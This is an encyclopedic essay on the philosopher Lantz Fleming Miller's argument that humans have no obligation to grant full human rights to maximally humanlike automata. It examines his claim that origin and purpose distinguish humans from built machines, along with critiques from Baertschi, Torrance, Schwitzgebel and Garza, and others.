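# Lantz Fleming Miller's argument against granting human rights to automata

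## Lantz Fleming Miller and the question of rights for humanlike machines

Lantz Fleming Miller is a philosopher who writes on human rights and the ethics of technology. In *Granting Automata Human Rights*, Miller (2015) concluded that humans would have no moral obligation to give the full set of human rights to a machine that matched them in every trait they value in themselves. He reasons that someone builds a machine for a purpose, while the human species simply came to be. He calls this human condition existential normative neutrality and thinks human rights depend on it.

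Philosophers had raised the subject long before Miller. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected, and by 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig was outlining possible legal futures for artificial intelligence. But Harris (2022) found in *The History of AI Rights Research* that researchers on the subject often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. Miller had made much the same complaint in 2015, when he wrote that the issue had not yet "cohered into a conversation". To remedy this, he framed the question narrowly enough that a reader could tell what would count as an answer.

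### Career and writings

Miller studied philosophy and writing at Columbia University and earned his doctorate in philosophy at the City University of New York Graduate Center. In his dissertation, *Why Should One Reproduce?* (2014), he argued that having children may be rational and moral for people who rank their values in a certain way. By 2017 he was at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Ashoka University, in India, lists him as a visiting associate professor who specialises in moral and socio-political philosophy.

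Several of his papers concern people whom the usual rights protections miss. A 2013 paper, according to its abstract on the PhilPeople directory, discusses what he calls self-delimiting peoples, indigenous groups who avoid all contact with the larger society. He argues that their rights go largely unprotected, partly because the larger society does not know them and they have no voice in it. In a 2016 article, he argues against policies that push indigenous peoples to assimilate. In a 2012 paper about automobiles, he argues that people are as responsible for using a technology as for anything else they do. Between 2014 and 2020 he also wrote about altering the human species, consent in the making of humanlike machines, and machines that care for patients. In *The Rationality Project*, Miller (2024) compares 21 senses of the word "rationality".

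Miller does not take human superiority for granted. In 2017 he listed three presuppositions that philosophers ought to examine: that *Homo sapiens* is the superior life-form, that humans can conquer nature, and that progress is inevitable and benign. His case against full rights for machines therefore has to work without the premise that humans are better than machines.

### The question of the 2015 paper

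Miller asks whether humans are morally obligated to extend full human rights to maximally humanlike automata, and he argues that they are not. His thesis does not rule out granting these rights voluntarily, though he thinks doing so would be unwise, for reasons of safety among others.

Miller uses "full human rights" to mean the complete set in major documents such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including the rights to vote and to found a family. He uses "human rights" alone more loosely, for a set that may omit some of these. He defines a human being biologically, as a member of *Homo sapiens*, and treats "person" as another word for a human being. Some philosophers hold that an ape or a machine could be a person without being human, and would argue for its rights on that basis. Miller's definitions rule out this argument, because under them an automaton is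 neither human nor a person. The remaining question is whether it has enough in common with humans to have the same rights anyway.

Miller's thesis concerns full human rights, so a proof that machines deserve some rights would not refute it. Animals, for example, have some protections, but no state lets them vote. The legal scholar Kate Darling argued in 2012 for limited protections for the social robots then on sale, on the ground that people who abuse a machine designed to evoke care may damage their own capacity for kindness. Miller thinks this reasoning is weak, since a human's caring response may be a sign that a being has rights but cannot be the source of those rights. Her conclusion is still compatible with his. He allows that there may be some justification for granting an automaton rights to property, religion, free speech and assembly while withholding reproduction and the vote.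 He also admits that this division is awkward to maintain, because once a machine has most of these rights, refusing it the last few starts to look arbitrary.

Full human rights also differ from moral status, which is the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A small child has moral status as high as any adult's, but nobody concludes that the child should vote. The philosopher John Basl suggested in 2014 that a machine identical to a human in its capacities and interests would be humanity's moral equal, whatever its origin. Miller responded that Basl had not said whether moral equality brings every right that adult humans have, and he wanted to answer that question.

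### The maximally humanlike automaton

Miller writes "automaton" where most authors write "robot", and he has asked other philosophers and engineers to do the same. "Robot" comes from the Czech word for forced labour, through Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial slaves revolt against their makers. In *Responsible research for the construction of maximally humanlike automata*, Miller (2017) objected that the word still suggests a slave, and that making a slave of anything, "even a horse or automobile", is morally questionable. He thought the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who had argued that robots should be slaves, would have done better to call them tools. He wanted a less loaded word, and "automaton" also covers much older artificial beings such as the golem of Jewish legend.

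A maximally humanlike automaton is a hypothetical machine that observers cannot tell from a human in looks, behaviour, speech or emotion. The humanoids that existed when Miller wrote fell far short. One of them, Aiko Chihira, greeted shoppers in a department store, but its designers had not tried to give it sentience or goals for its life. To define this maximum, Miller adapted the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge at a console exchanges messages with a computer and a human in another room and tries to work out which is which. In Miller's version, at least one human and one automaton interact face to face with each other, and perhaps with other people, for a set period, such as two hours. If the assessors still cannot tell which is the machine, the machine passes. He calls this the three-dimensional Turing test, but concedes that it has four dimensions, because the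 machine must keep moving and talking over time.

Other philosophers had already made Turing's test harder. Stevan Harnad added bodily behaviour to conversation, and a later proposal, the Truly Total Turing Test, also required the judges to know the candidate's whole history. Miller's test leaves history out, even though he believes a machine's history is the only thing that separates it from a human where rights are concerned. An automaton could therefore pass his test perfectly and still, on his 2015 argument, have no claim to full human rights.

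Nobody had built a humanlike automaton, and many of Miller's readers would think one impossible, but he argues that extreme cases are good for testing assumptions. Plato examined justice by describing an unlikely republic, and Putnam examined how words refer to things by imagining a liquid that resembles water in every ordinary way but has a different chemical make-up. Miller uses the humanlike automaton in the same way. There are dozens of reasons to refuse the vote to a robotic vacuum cleaner, so the refusal doesn't show which reason counts. If a machine didn't differ from humans in looks, conduct, intelligence or feeling, someone who still refused it the vote would have to say what the remaining difference was and why it mattered.

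A company that made a machine this humanlike could not sell it, since the sale would amount to slavery, so the company would have no commercial reason to make it. Miller calls this the Humanlike Automaton Marketing paradox and avoids it by supposing that a rich idealist or misanthrope in Silicon Valley builds the machine anyway. In 2017 he added more ordinary motives: engineers like solving hard problems, success would bring prestige, the research might have useful by-products, and some inventors look forward to a future in which machines dominate.

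#### What two hours of observation cannot show

Passing the test would show only that observers failed to tell the machine from a human, not that the machine felt anything. Miller himself raises the objection that a machine might behave intelligently throughout and have no experience at all. He mentions a possible reply, that nothing could display humanlike intelligence without being conscious, but he gives no argument for it, and a sceptic would dispute exactly that claim. Harris recounts that the philosopher Michael Scriven raised a similar worry in 1960, when he called Turing's test "oversimple" as a way of finding out whether a robot had feelings. Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it had feelings. But the examiner would still need to know that the robot understood the question.

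The problem is less serious for the 2015 argument than it looks, because Miller supposes from the outset that the automata have human-level sentience, consciousness and intelligence, and asks what would follow. He therefore cannot argue that the machines lack consciousness, and he does not try to. The problem remains in full outside the thought experiment. In *What You Are and Its Affects on Moral Status*, a 2021 review essay, Miller wrote that a device without sentience or awareness would not qualify for basic human rights, any more than a bicycle needs liberty. He also reported the philosopher Susan Schneider's concern that, without an irrefutable test, researchers could not know whether a device they were developing was conscious. Together, the two texts suggest that a machine would need consciousness to have human rights, but that consciousness would not be enough to give it all of them.

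### The two arguments Miller sets out to defeat

The main argument for machine rights that Miller opposes follows the pattern of *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book about the widening of moral concern. Proponents argue that only freeborn white male Greeks were considered worthy of full citizenship in ancient Greece, and only freeborn white men of European descent were considered worthy of full rights in the early United States. Over time, people extended full rights to black and Asian people, those born in slavery, women and eventually homosexuals, and at least some rights to some animals. Since engineers now plan to make automata more and more humanlike, proponents conclude that automata with sufficient capacities should one day have human rights too, perhaps in full.

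The argument does not follow as it stands, and Miller notes that it may need further premises. Past extensions of rights show that people have often wrongly excluded others, but not that everything now excluded deserves rights. The missing premise is presumably that each extension was right because the excluded group already had the traits that matter, such as sentience and intelligence, and that a good enough automaton would have them too. Miller attacks this premise by contending that automata lack one feature on which human rights depend, an origin without a maker's purpose. The extension to animals also gives the argument limited support, because animals are the only nonhumans in this history and received some rights but never the full set. Writers on machine rights still rely on that precedent. Harris searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial beings and found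 the word "animals" in 216 of them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) make a tighter version of the argument, without appealing to history, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They hold that anyone who would treat two kinds of being differently must either name a relevant difference between them or accept that they have the same moral claims. They use humans as the standard because people agree more readily that humans have rights than on why they have them. Miller's paper can be read as an attempt to name such a difference, and this reading makes his position harder to dismiss than reading him as an opponent of moral progress.

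According to the argument from fear, even if automata became so much more capable than humans that people felt endangered, people would have no moral reason to curtail the machines' rights for their own security, because doing so would contradict the reasons for having human rights. Societies do not normally deny people the vote for being stronger or cleverer than their neighbours. Miller also cites Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which warn that machines deprived of rights might become a threat.

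Miller treats the argument from fear as dependent on the expanding circle, and he seems right. One can only curtail a right that someone has or ought to have. If automata have no claim to full human rights, then people who withhold those rights, even out of fear, are not sacrificing anyone's claim for the sake of their own safety. The argument from fear therefore depends on another argument to establish that automata have such a claim.

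### Properties or relationships

Philosophers writing on machines around 2015 mostly explained moral status in one of two ways. The property-based approach, which its defenders also call realism, bases it on a being's own properties. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, ties moral status closely to the capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering, and regards both as objective facts about a being. On this view, if a machine can suffer, its suffering matters morally even if no one notices it.

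The social-relational approach bases a being's moral status on how people live with and respond to it, rather than on properties that could be detected inside it. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, its leading advocates in this debate, draw on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the encounter with another comes before any theory of what the other is.

Either approach can support rights for automata, so Miller has to resist both. He objects to the relational approach because people relate to robots differently. One person treats a robot as a pet while another sees a lifeless object, and Coeckelbergh does not explain how such responses could lead to a shared view of machine rights. Miller is closer to the realists, since he too looks for a fact about the being itself, but he picks a different fact. Torrance had considered the same extreme case and asked what reason anyone could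 have for denying that such creatures share human experience, apart from the "(surely irrelevant!) fact that unlike us they were fabricated". Miller objects that Torrance never explains why fabrication is irrelevant. But Torrance's remark is about whether the creatures can feel, and it is hard to see how being made in a laboratory would affect that. Miller needs the stronger claim that origin bears on rights even when the creatures undoubtedly feel.

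## The difference Miller sees between humans and built machines

To argue that fabrication matters, Miller first has to say what it is. He does so with three predicates, expressions that become true or false once someone fills in the blanks:

- A(x): x has come into existence.
- C(x,y): some entity y has constructed x.
- P(x,y,z): some entity y has constructed x for purpose z.

Here x is any material thing, and y can be anything. Whatever someone constructs has come into existence, so C and P each imply A. But A implies neither C nor P, because a thing may come into existence without a constructor. Miller's argument depends on this possibility.

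Anything constructed for a purpose (P) has been constructed (C), so P implies C. Miller adds that C implies P, because he uses "construct" to mean bringing something into being for some purpose of one's own. The two predicates are therefore true of exactly the same things. He distinguishes them only because he admits that someone might construct a thing by accident. In his example, lightning strikes a house and jolts the hand of a person holding a hammer, and the hammer knocks a rock into the shape of a perfect plate. He wonders whether the constructor is the lightning, the person, or whoever walks in and recognises a plate, then excludes such cases as highly improbable.

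A more likely accident is that engineers deliberately build a machine and unintentionally make it conscious. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) took this possibility seriously and proposed a norm that nobody should create "or even risk" conscious suffering in artificial agents without good reasons. If a parcel-sorting machine turned out to be conscious, P would be true of it, since its makers built it to sort parcels. But nobody would have intended its consciousness, the one trait that raises the question of rights. Miller's thought experiment avoids this complication because his builders set out to make a humanlike being.

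### Existential normative neutrality

Humans and automata have both come into existence, so A does not distinguish them. Miller strengthens it to AS(x), "x simply came into being", meaning that x came into existence and nobody constructed it for any purpose. He holds that AS is true of humans and other animals but false of automata. Humans exist because "a long time ago molecules started agglomerating", and evolution, as he understands it, is a series of events with no goal.

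Miller calls this property existential normative neutrality, "normative" because it concerns rules. Before engineers build an automaton, other people can make a rule that it must or must not exist. Nobody could have made such a rule for the human species, because there was no one to make rules before it existed. Morality concerns what people do, so Miller infers that it applies to the arrival of automata but not to the arrival of humans. A rhinoceros also has this property, so it does not rank humans above other creatures.

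Miller treats AS and existential normative neutrality as the same thing, but something could be neutral without satisfying AS, because AS rules out any constructor and neutrality rules out only an agent who follows a norm. He remarks in a footnote that gods in creation stories commonly act by arbitrary command or on a whim, not by a rule. If so, humans could have a maker and still be neutral, but then an automaton that an inventor threw together on a whim would seem to be neutral too. Miller would presumably answer that the inventor at least had the purpose of building the automaton, but a god who made humans on a whim had that much purpose too, so AS is the safer version of the premise.

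### The version for believers

Many people believe that a god made humans for a purpose, and so believe AS is false. Miller accepts that he may alienate some of these readers, but notes that a theist could instead believe that God set the universe going and humans arose by chance. For everyone else, he offers a second version of the premise, based on the idea of a comprehensive doctrine. The political philosopher John Rawls used this term for a full view of life's meaning or value. Miller uses it for views that explain how a person, humanity or the universe came to exist and for what purpose. Religions are the most prominent examples, but he also mentions an atheist doctrine, which holds that evolution is the universe shaping matter into more complex forms and that humanity's destiny is to help it along.

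A liberal state may not impose a comprehensive doctrine on its citizens, and Miller thinks the major human rights documents don't impose one either. Anyone who says that C or P is true of *Homo sapiens* holds such a doctrine, so the state cannot base policy on it. But AS also looks like a comprehensive doctrine, because it denies that humans have a maker. Miller therefore introduces a neutral version, AS′(x). Under AS′, citizens agree that humans have somehow come to be, and that nobody can say for sure what agency, if any, produced them or for what purpose. When they make policy, they treat one another "as if their being had no given purpose". A believer can do this without giving up the belief, just as a devout judge can leave theology out of a ruling.

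More readers can accept the second version, but it changes the premise. Someone who accepts AS thinks that humans and automata actually originated in different ways. A believer who accepts only AS′ thinks that both have makers with purposes, and that the difference lies in the evidence, because anyone can check who built the automaton. Miller describes his distinction as ontological, meaning that it concerns what the two kinds of being are, whereas AS′ concerns only what citizens may assume about them in public. An opponent will ask why citizens could not ignore a machine's purpose too, but that question concerns the step from origin to rights.

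### Whether origin is intrinsic

Differences in origin can be trivial, as with birthplace, but Miller argues that this one matters because an artifact's purpose is one of its intrinsic properties. He calls a property intrinsic if an object must have it to be the kind of thing it is. People make shovels to dig with, and without that purpose, he says, the object is just a mass of metal. A shovel remains a shovel even if someone washes clothes with it. Dirt on the blade is extrinsic, because the shovel would be a shovel without it.

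Miller directs this argument against Bernard Baertschi, a philosopher at the University of Geneva, who wrote in 2012 that being created is "not an intrinsic property, but an extrinsic one". Baertschi had already explained his reasoning in *La vie artificielle* (2009), a study for the Swiss ethics committee on non-human biotechnology. He calls a property intrinsic if it characterises a thing in itself, whatever surrounds it. Self-awareness is intrinsic because a person abandoned on a desert island keeps it, whereas being loved by one's mother is extrinsic. Baertschi counts how a thing came about as extrinsic. A chemist who heats silica gets the same glass that a volcano produces, and he argues that an artificial organism likewise has the same moral status as a natural one with the same essential properties.

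Miller replies that it is awkward, if not spurious, to say that evolution constructed humans, because this turns a scientific concept into an agent. He concludes that humans have the one-place property AS, while a synthetic organism has the two-place property C. He is right about evolution, but Baertschi's argument requires only that having a creator is a relation to someone else and so extrinsic.

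The notation supports Baertschi's view. Both philosophers associate the intrinsic with one-place predicates and the relational with predicates of two or more places, and C(x,y) has two. AS(x) is written with only one, but it means that no y constructed x, so it is also relational. Similarly, "childless" is a one-place predicate that describes someone's relation to other people.

Part of the dispute is verbal, because Miller and Baertschi mean different things by "intrinsic". A banknote shows how both could be right. It must come from a central bank to be a banknote, so its origin is intrinsic in Miller's sense, but no one could discover that origin by examining the paper, so it is extrinsic in Baertschi's. A perfect forgery differs from a real note only in its history, yet shopkeepers are still entitled to refuse it. Origin can therefore determine what kind of thing something is, which can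 have legal consequences. But banknotes have their value by convention, whereas a being that can suffer has interests whether or not anyone has agreed to recognise them.

### From shovels to conscious beings

Unlike the shovel, a maximally humanlike automaton without its purpose would still be a conscious being with human-level intelligence and feeling. One could describe much of what it is without mentioning its maker, as Miller himself does when he imagines an automaton that escapes and spends its life sipping cocktails by the seashore. He insists that its constructors' purpose still defines it, but nothing in the life he describes depends on that purpose.

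The comparison also confuses two senses of "purpose", function and motive. A shovel's function is digging. The smith may have made it to earn money or impress a neighbour, but nobody would define a shovel by that motive. The purposes Miller mentions for automata are mostly motives. Constructors might build one to prove what amazing brains they have, or "merely to construct such an entity". These motives explain why the automaton exists, but they do not give it a function, so they cannot define it as digging defines a shovel.

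Miller could repair the comparison by supposing that the constructors give their automaton a job. His 2017 paper on research consent makes this difficult, because he argues there that if a humanlike being cannot have its role settled in advance, a maximally humanlike automaton should be fully autonomous about the kind of life it leads. A machine designed as a particular person's spouse, or as a killer, "would not be fully human". The two papers are consistent if the purpose he means in 2015 is a motive and the role he means in 2017 is a function. But the shovel has a function, so on that reading it no longer supports what he says about automata.

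Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that machines are built. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe more to humanlike machines because people made them. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* extends the point to artificial life in general. Miller agrees that people are responsible for what they create in a way they are not for what nature gives them, and he finds Baertschi compelling on this. But he uses that responsibility mainly to defend people's freedom not to create such beings.

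### Humans with purposes, machines without them

The premise would fail if humans also had given purposes, or if automata could lose theirs. For example, a couple might have a child because they need help on the farm. Miller replies that his distinction applies to the whole species, and to individuals as members of it, so the couple's plans do not change the fact that nobody planned humans. He adds that the child may accept or reject the parents' purpose, whereas an automaton has no choice about the purpose for which it was built.

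The second reply is weak. The child can refuse to farm, and the automaton can refuse to do what its makers wanted, as the one at the seashore evidently has. Neither can change why someone brought it into existence. If the automaton's refusal does not count because it leaves the original reason unchanged, the child's refusal should not count either. Miller therefore has to rely on the first reply, which requires treating origin as a property of kinds.

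Miller also finds it implausible that every organism has a built-in purpose of reproducing. A rhinoceros that never breeds is still a rhinoceros, and if all rhinoceroses happened not to breed and the species died out, it is unclear what purpose they would have failed to fulfil. Baertschi does attribute a *telos*, or end, to living things, but he means a good of their own, which does not require a maker with a purpose in mind.

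Miller argues that technicians who perform in-vitro fertilisation create a human being only in a very loose sense, as a couple do by having intercourse, even though bringing egg and sperm together in a laboratory seems closer to construction. Embryological development, a biochemical process that nobody designed, forms the child. In 2017 Miller added that it matters whether the development itself is an experiment, not how someone triggered it. This is a good answer for ordinary in-vitro fertilisation, where the technicians do not decide what the process will build, but it would be less convincing if they did.

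Miller also considers an automaton that can reprogram itself and choose its own purposes. He replies that its constructors would still have built it with that potential, and for that purpose. This is true of the automaton's origin, but an automaton built to choose its own purposes would be as free to direct its life as anyone else. In a 2024 review of David Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot*, Miller wrote that an automaton truly resembling humans would have to develop a will, which could lead it beyond its creators' intentions. Its original purpose would then be only a fact about its past. Miller's premise requires no more than that, but it is much less than "purpose" suggests when the example is a shovel.

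Self-reproducing automata are a harder case for Miller. After many generations, every living automaton would have automata for parents, and the engineers might be long dead. Miller says later generations might resemble humans in this respect, but their constructors' purposes would still define them. This fits his treatment of the farm child, where the origin of the kind also outweighs the circumstances of the individual. But he also says that in nature, reproduction with random mutation and genetic drift produces new species without anyone constructing them. If automata copied themselves imperfectly for long enough, the same process could presumably produce a new kind of automaton that no engineer had planned. On his own account of species, it is hard to see why that kind would have a constructor.

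The last objection is that there is no boundary between evolution and engineering. Human hands are a product of evolution, so perhaps they are one more natural force shaping life, and automata have arisen by happenstance like everything else. Miller allows that one could see it this way, but he rejects the view because, if whatever people make simply happens, their judgment about what they ought to make loses its force. In his review of Gunkel's book, he similarly complained that the robot builders in it appear "will-less". He also asks why scissors should not have full human rights if the boundary between humans and artifacts disappears.

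The point about judgment is sound, but the one about scissors fails because anyone can distinguish scissors from humanlike automata by noting that scissors are not conscious. Miller's critics don't need the objection anyway. Baertschi sets aside the idea that all human products are natural, defines the artificial as what humans make, and still denies that the distinction between natural and artificial affects moral status.

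### A human with a synthetic genome

Suppose that scientists assemble a complete human genome from chemicals and place it in an egg cell after removing the cell's own nucleus. A woman carries the embryo to term and gives birth to a healthy, ordinary girl. The scientists made her to show that they could. Nobody has done this, but in 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's laboratory announced a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) started from that announcement and concluded that an organism's genealogy makes no difference to its moral status. On their view, the girl clearly has the same moral status as any other child.

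For Miller it is not. His answer about in-vitro fertilisation covers only part of the girl's case, because undesigned biochemistry formed her body but followed a genome that the scientists had assembled. Elsewhere in the 2015 paper, he says that a synthetic organism has the property "X is constructed by Y" when humans bring it into being through a set of processes. If that applies to the girl, then C is true of her, and so is P, since the scientists had a purpose. Miller's distinction would then class her with automata, although no test of her body or mind could tell her from other children. His 2017 paper does not resolve this, because it covers only mechanical automata and excludes any made of biological parts.

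His species-level reading gives a more acceptable result. Miller writes that all beings that have arisen as *Homo sapiens* are "soundly human" and deserve full human rights. If the girl's biology is enough to make her a member of the species, she belongs to a species that nobody planned and has the same rights as the child on the farm. If membership requires ordinary human descent, her status is less clear, because she has a human egg cell and a human birth mother but a synthetic genome. Miller defines humans biologically but doesn't say which test he means. He would very likely count her as human, as would nearly everyone else.

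But if she has full rights, then being constructed for a purpose does not by itself disqualify anyone. The girl and the automaton may have makers with the same motive, and perhaps neither has an assigned role in life. The automaton is excluded because its whole kind has a maker. Suppose the same scientists now alter a second genome so heavily that the resulting child belongs to a new species, though she thinks and feels as the first does. On the species-level reading, the first girl qualifies for full rights and the second does not. Baertschi discusses a similar case, a Neanderthal recreated from its genetic programme, and concludes that people should treat it as a person because its capacities would be like those of *Homo sapiens*. By that standard, both girls would be persons.

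## Whether that difference justifies withholding full human rights

Even if every humanlike automaton has a maker with a purpose and the human species has neither, Miller still needs an argument for denying automata rights such as voting or founding a family. He bases it on what he takes human rights to be for. In his view, nobody gave humans a purpose, so they must find their own if they want one, and they have rights at least partly so that they are free to look. An automaton already has the purpose its constructors gave it. Miller concludes that the basis of human rights does not extend to automata, and that humans therefore have no obligation to grant them the full set.

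Miller finds a common theme in the main human rights theories and documents: people need protection from others who would impose purposes on them without their consent. He admits that someone could deny that rights are basically about this, but he thinks few would. The theme fits freedom of religion and the ban on slavery. It fits the ban on torture less well, because torture is agonising whether or not the torturer has a purpose for the victim, and a conscious automaton could be in agony too.

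### Support from theories of rights

Miller draws on the history of human rights to support his argument. Natural law theorists such as the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius derived rights from humans' social and rational nature. Hobbes, Locke and Kant treated rights as limits on how others may treat any human being. The contemporary philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that both traditions have lost their metaphysical backing, so human rights now need a political justification. He also argues that "all and only human beings" give rise to the relevant moral concerns. Miller adds that even when people thought of murder as an offence against God, they judged it by what it did to the victim. He argues that theorists at every stage took the human being as given and didn't need to know what humans were for.

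This shows that someone can believe in human rights without assigning humans a purpose. Miller needs to show that the theories would stop applying to a being that had one, which doesn't follow, because a theory can leave purpose out without excluding beings that have one. He conflates the two claims when he writes that natural law theory "allows" that humans are existentially normatively neutral, and then that natural rights theory "implicitly acknowledges" it.

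Some of the philosophers Miller cites even give grounds for the opposite conclusion. Grotius's theory rests on being social and rational, and a maximally humanlike automaton would be both. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people may not harm one another because they are all God's workmanship, sent into the world on God's business. For him, having a maker with a purpose was a reason to have rights. Kant thought humanity was destined for moral improvement, but Miller points out that Kant did not make anyone's rights depend on pursuing that destiny. If people can have a purpose, ignore it and keep their rights, though, it is unclear why having one should disqualify an automaton. Pogge's phrase does not settle the matter either, since in Miller's account Pogge is contrasting humans with God, not with machines.

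### Why a rhinoceros has no vote

Existential normative neutrality cannot be enough for full human rights, because on Miller's account a rhinoceros has it too. His argument suggests that the relevant difference is that humans have to work out what to do with their lives, while rhinoceroses presumably don't. But an automaton with human-level intelligence and feeling could also ask what to do with its life.

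Miller could answer that full rights require both the ability to choose a purpose and the absence of a given one. He would then need a separate reason for the second requirement. Protection from imposed purposes is a poor reason, because a being designed to serve someone else's ends needs that protection more than a being for whom nobody had plans. Slave owners had purposes for enslaved women's children before those children were born, and nobody now thinks that this weakened the children's claim to freedom. Miller would say, correctly, that the children belonged to a species without a purpose, but the owners put individual children to work, and those children needed protection as individuals.

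Miller also gives a simpler answer, that rights go with the species. He observes that humans with little intelligence or sentience still have full human rights, because others recognise them as *Homo sapiens*. This is a difficulty for anyone who makes rights depend on a high level of mental ability. But it shows only that a human can have rights without such ability, not that a nonhuman with it would lack them. And if belonging to *Homo sapiens* is enough, Miller hardly needs the argument about makers and purposes.

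### A vote against construction

Miller argues that a community may decide whether automata exist. He imagines the public voting to forbid a proposed machine that nobody could tell from a human, and compares this to a vote against building a weapon of mass destruction. The inventors might protest that the law violated their right to pursue happiness, but a fair court could rule that the public's interest in life and safety outweighed that right. The law would not wrong the machine, because the machine would never have existed.

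All this seems right, but it doesn't settle what people would owe the machine if the inventors built it in secret. Miller considers this case and compares the machine to a historic house, which has no claim to exist before it is built and afterwards has one mostly because people value it. If the builders had used explosive materials, people might well want the house gone. But houses and weapons have no interests, and Miller's automaton is conscious. A couple has no duty to have a child, but once they have one, they can't justify neglecting it by saying they didn't have to have it.

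If a majority may vote to stop automata from coming into existence, perhaps it may also vote to stop an unpopular ethnic group from having children. Miller replies that all humans have the same origin, so his distinction gives no ground for singling out any group. A general ban on human reproduction would interrupt a process integral to beings who already exist, but a ban on building the first automata would not, because no automata would exist yet. This argument works for the first automata, but if the inventors had already built some that could reproduce, banning their reproduction would interrupt such a process.

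### The tycoon's voters

In Miller's most concrete example, a Silicon Valley "Zillionaire" finds a cheap way to manufacture maximally humanlike automata. He makes thousands of them in a democracy of one million people that grants automata full human rights, and he designs their purposes so that they all vote for him or for his favourite tyrant. If he makes enough, he can overturn the democracy. Miller argues that any policy to protect the state would amount to curtailing the automata's rights, even if it let them keep the vote. He thinks it is more consistent to say that beings constructed for a purpose do not share the basis of human rights.

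The danger is real, and it comes partly from the automata's origin, since nobody can manufacture adult human voters. But Miller has already described a remedy. If the public may vote to forbid the construction of automata, it may also limit how many a tycoon builds. That would restrict the tycoon's freedom without taking rights from any existing automaton.

These voters are also probably not maximally humanlike. By Miller's 2017 standard, a machine designed for a fixed role is not fully human, and automata that can only vote as their maker wishes seem to have such a role. If they can change their minds, the tycoon cannot count on their votes. The example is therefore a good argument against giving the vote to machines whose makers control their political choices, but a much weaker argument against giving it to one independent automaton living by the sea.

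### How far the conclusion reaches

Miller calls his approach hypothetical because it depends on a widely held belief about what human rights are and why humans deserve them. He addresses readers who believe humans simply came to be, or who agree that a liberal state should treat citizens as if they had. Someone who thinks rights protect a being's interests, whatever its origin, could accept everything he writes about makers and still reject his conclusion.

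Miller concludes only that people are not obligated to grant automata full human rights, which leaves room for granting them many lesser rights. He never settles which ones. Early in the paper he allows that people might grant automata the right to reproduce without granting full human rights, but near the end he withholds both that right and the right to vote. In his 2021 review essay, Miller wrote that a conscious machine would have a stronger claim to certain rights than an unconscious one, but he did not specify those rights.

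His lists also leave out the right to life, which is a serious gap. Miller says one advantage of withholding full rights is that people would keep the power to dismantle automata "once existing", and so to correct their makers' mistakes. But if automata have no claim to the full set of rights, it follows only that they have no claim to at least one of them, which might be the right to vote. Miller doesn't try to show that a conscious being of this kind has no right to life, as he would have to do to justify dismantling it.

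His other practical reasons have the same limitation. He argues that nobody can be sure what an automaton's constructors ultimately intend, that powerful technologies are hard enough to control without giving them rights, and that people who live among humanlike machines might start to see themselves as artifacts too. These are sensible reasons not to build such machines, but they do little to settle what people would owe to one that already existed.

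### If humans had a designer

If geneticists found conclusive evidence that visitors from another planet had engineered *Homo sapiens* to work in their mines, the human species would have a maker and a purpose. If human rights depend on having neither, humans would have lost the basis of their rights, or would never have had it. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion. People would more likely think they badly needed their rights as protection if the visitors returned.

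Miller sets aside "science-fiction scenarios" in which the universe is a toy of gigantic extraterrestrials. But he can't dismiss them for being far-fetched, because he defends his own automaton as an extreme case worth imagining to test assumptions. The version of his premise for believers doesn't help either. It asks citizens to act as if humans had no given purpose because nobody can say for sure whether they have one, but in such a scenario everybody could.

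Miller cannot answer that citizens should ignore the visitors' purpose, because that purpose would be demonstrable, and he argues that people should not ignore "demonstrable purposes". He makes this argument in reply to an objector who asks why the public could not ignore a machine's purpose, just as believers set aside the purpose they think God gave humans. Miller calls this a category error, arguing that a believer sets aside a personal doctrine that no one can verify, whereas a machine's purpose is an objective fact.

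The rule is doubtful even in ordinary life. Some parents have used embryo selection to conceive a child whose cord blood or bone marrow could treat a sick sibling. The clinic's records may prove that purpose, but it has no bearing on the child's rights, including the right to vote as an adult. Miller therefore has to show both that a machine has a purpose and that this purpose is relevant to its rights.

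Miller might instead rely on the paper's claim that humans "discern, affirm, and thereby realize human rights" and so may fairly decide which kinds of being have them. Humans could still do this even if they had a designer. But the claim would base rights on human authority rather than on humans' lack of a purpose, and people with the authority to decide who has rights have often used it badly.

### Past exclusions

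Miller anticipates the objection that he is repeating the mistake of people who denied rights to women and nonwhites on the ground that they were a fundamentally different kind of being, without souls. He answers that this history is wrong. Missionaries went to great lengths to convert nonwhite peoples, and women took part in rites meant to secure their place in heaven, which would make little sense if most people thought these groups had no souls. In his account, those who withheld rights mainly argued that these groups lacked the proper conduct, roles and responsibility.

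Miller may well be right about the souls, but that correction doesn't help him much, because if conduct was the test, a maximally humanlike automaton would pass it. The better reply is that those who excluded people in the past were wrong about them, whereas Miller is right that automata have makers. So the comparison can't refute him, but it does give a reason to ask for a good argument that the difference matters.

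### Philosophers who discount origin

When Torrance called fabrication irrelevant, he was writing about whether artificial creatures could feel. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write on the risks and ethics of AI, state a principle about moral status itself. Their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same function and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came to exist. Miller's automaton meets these conditions almost by definition.

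Miller could consistently accept the principle, because a being can have full moral status without the vote, as a small child does. But children lack the vote because they are immature, a functional difference that the automaton does not have. Miller would have to explain how origin can affect a being's rights without affecting its status. His tycoon example comes closest to an explanation, since the ease of manufacturing voters is a reason for caution about the vote regardless of how much any one voter matters.

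Schwitzgebel and Garza's view that people owe more to machines they have made is compatible with ontogeny non-discrimination. Parents likewise owe their own child special care, even though that child has no higher moral status than other children. The extra duty need not include granting machines the vote, so it does not refute Miller's conclusion that people need not grant them full human rights. But it does make it harder to infer that nobody owes a machine anything from the fact that nobody had to build it.

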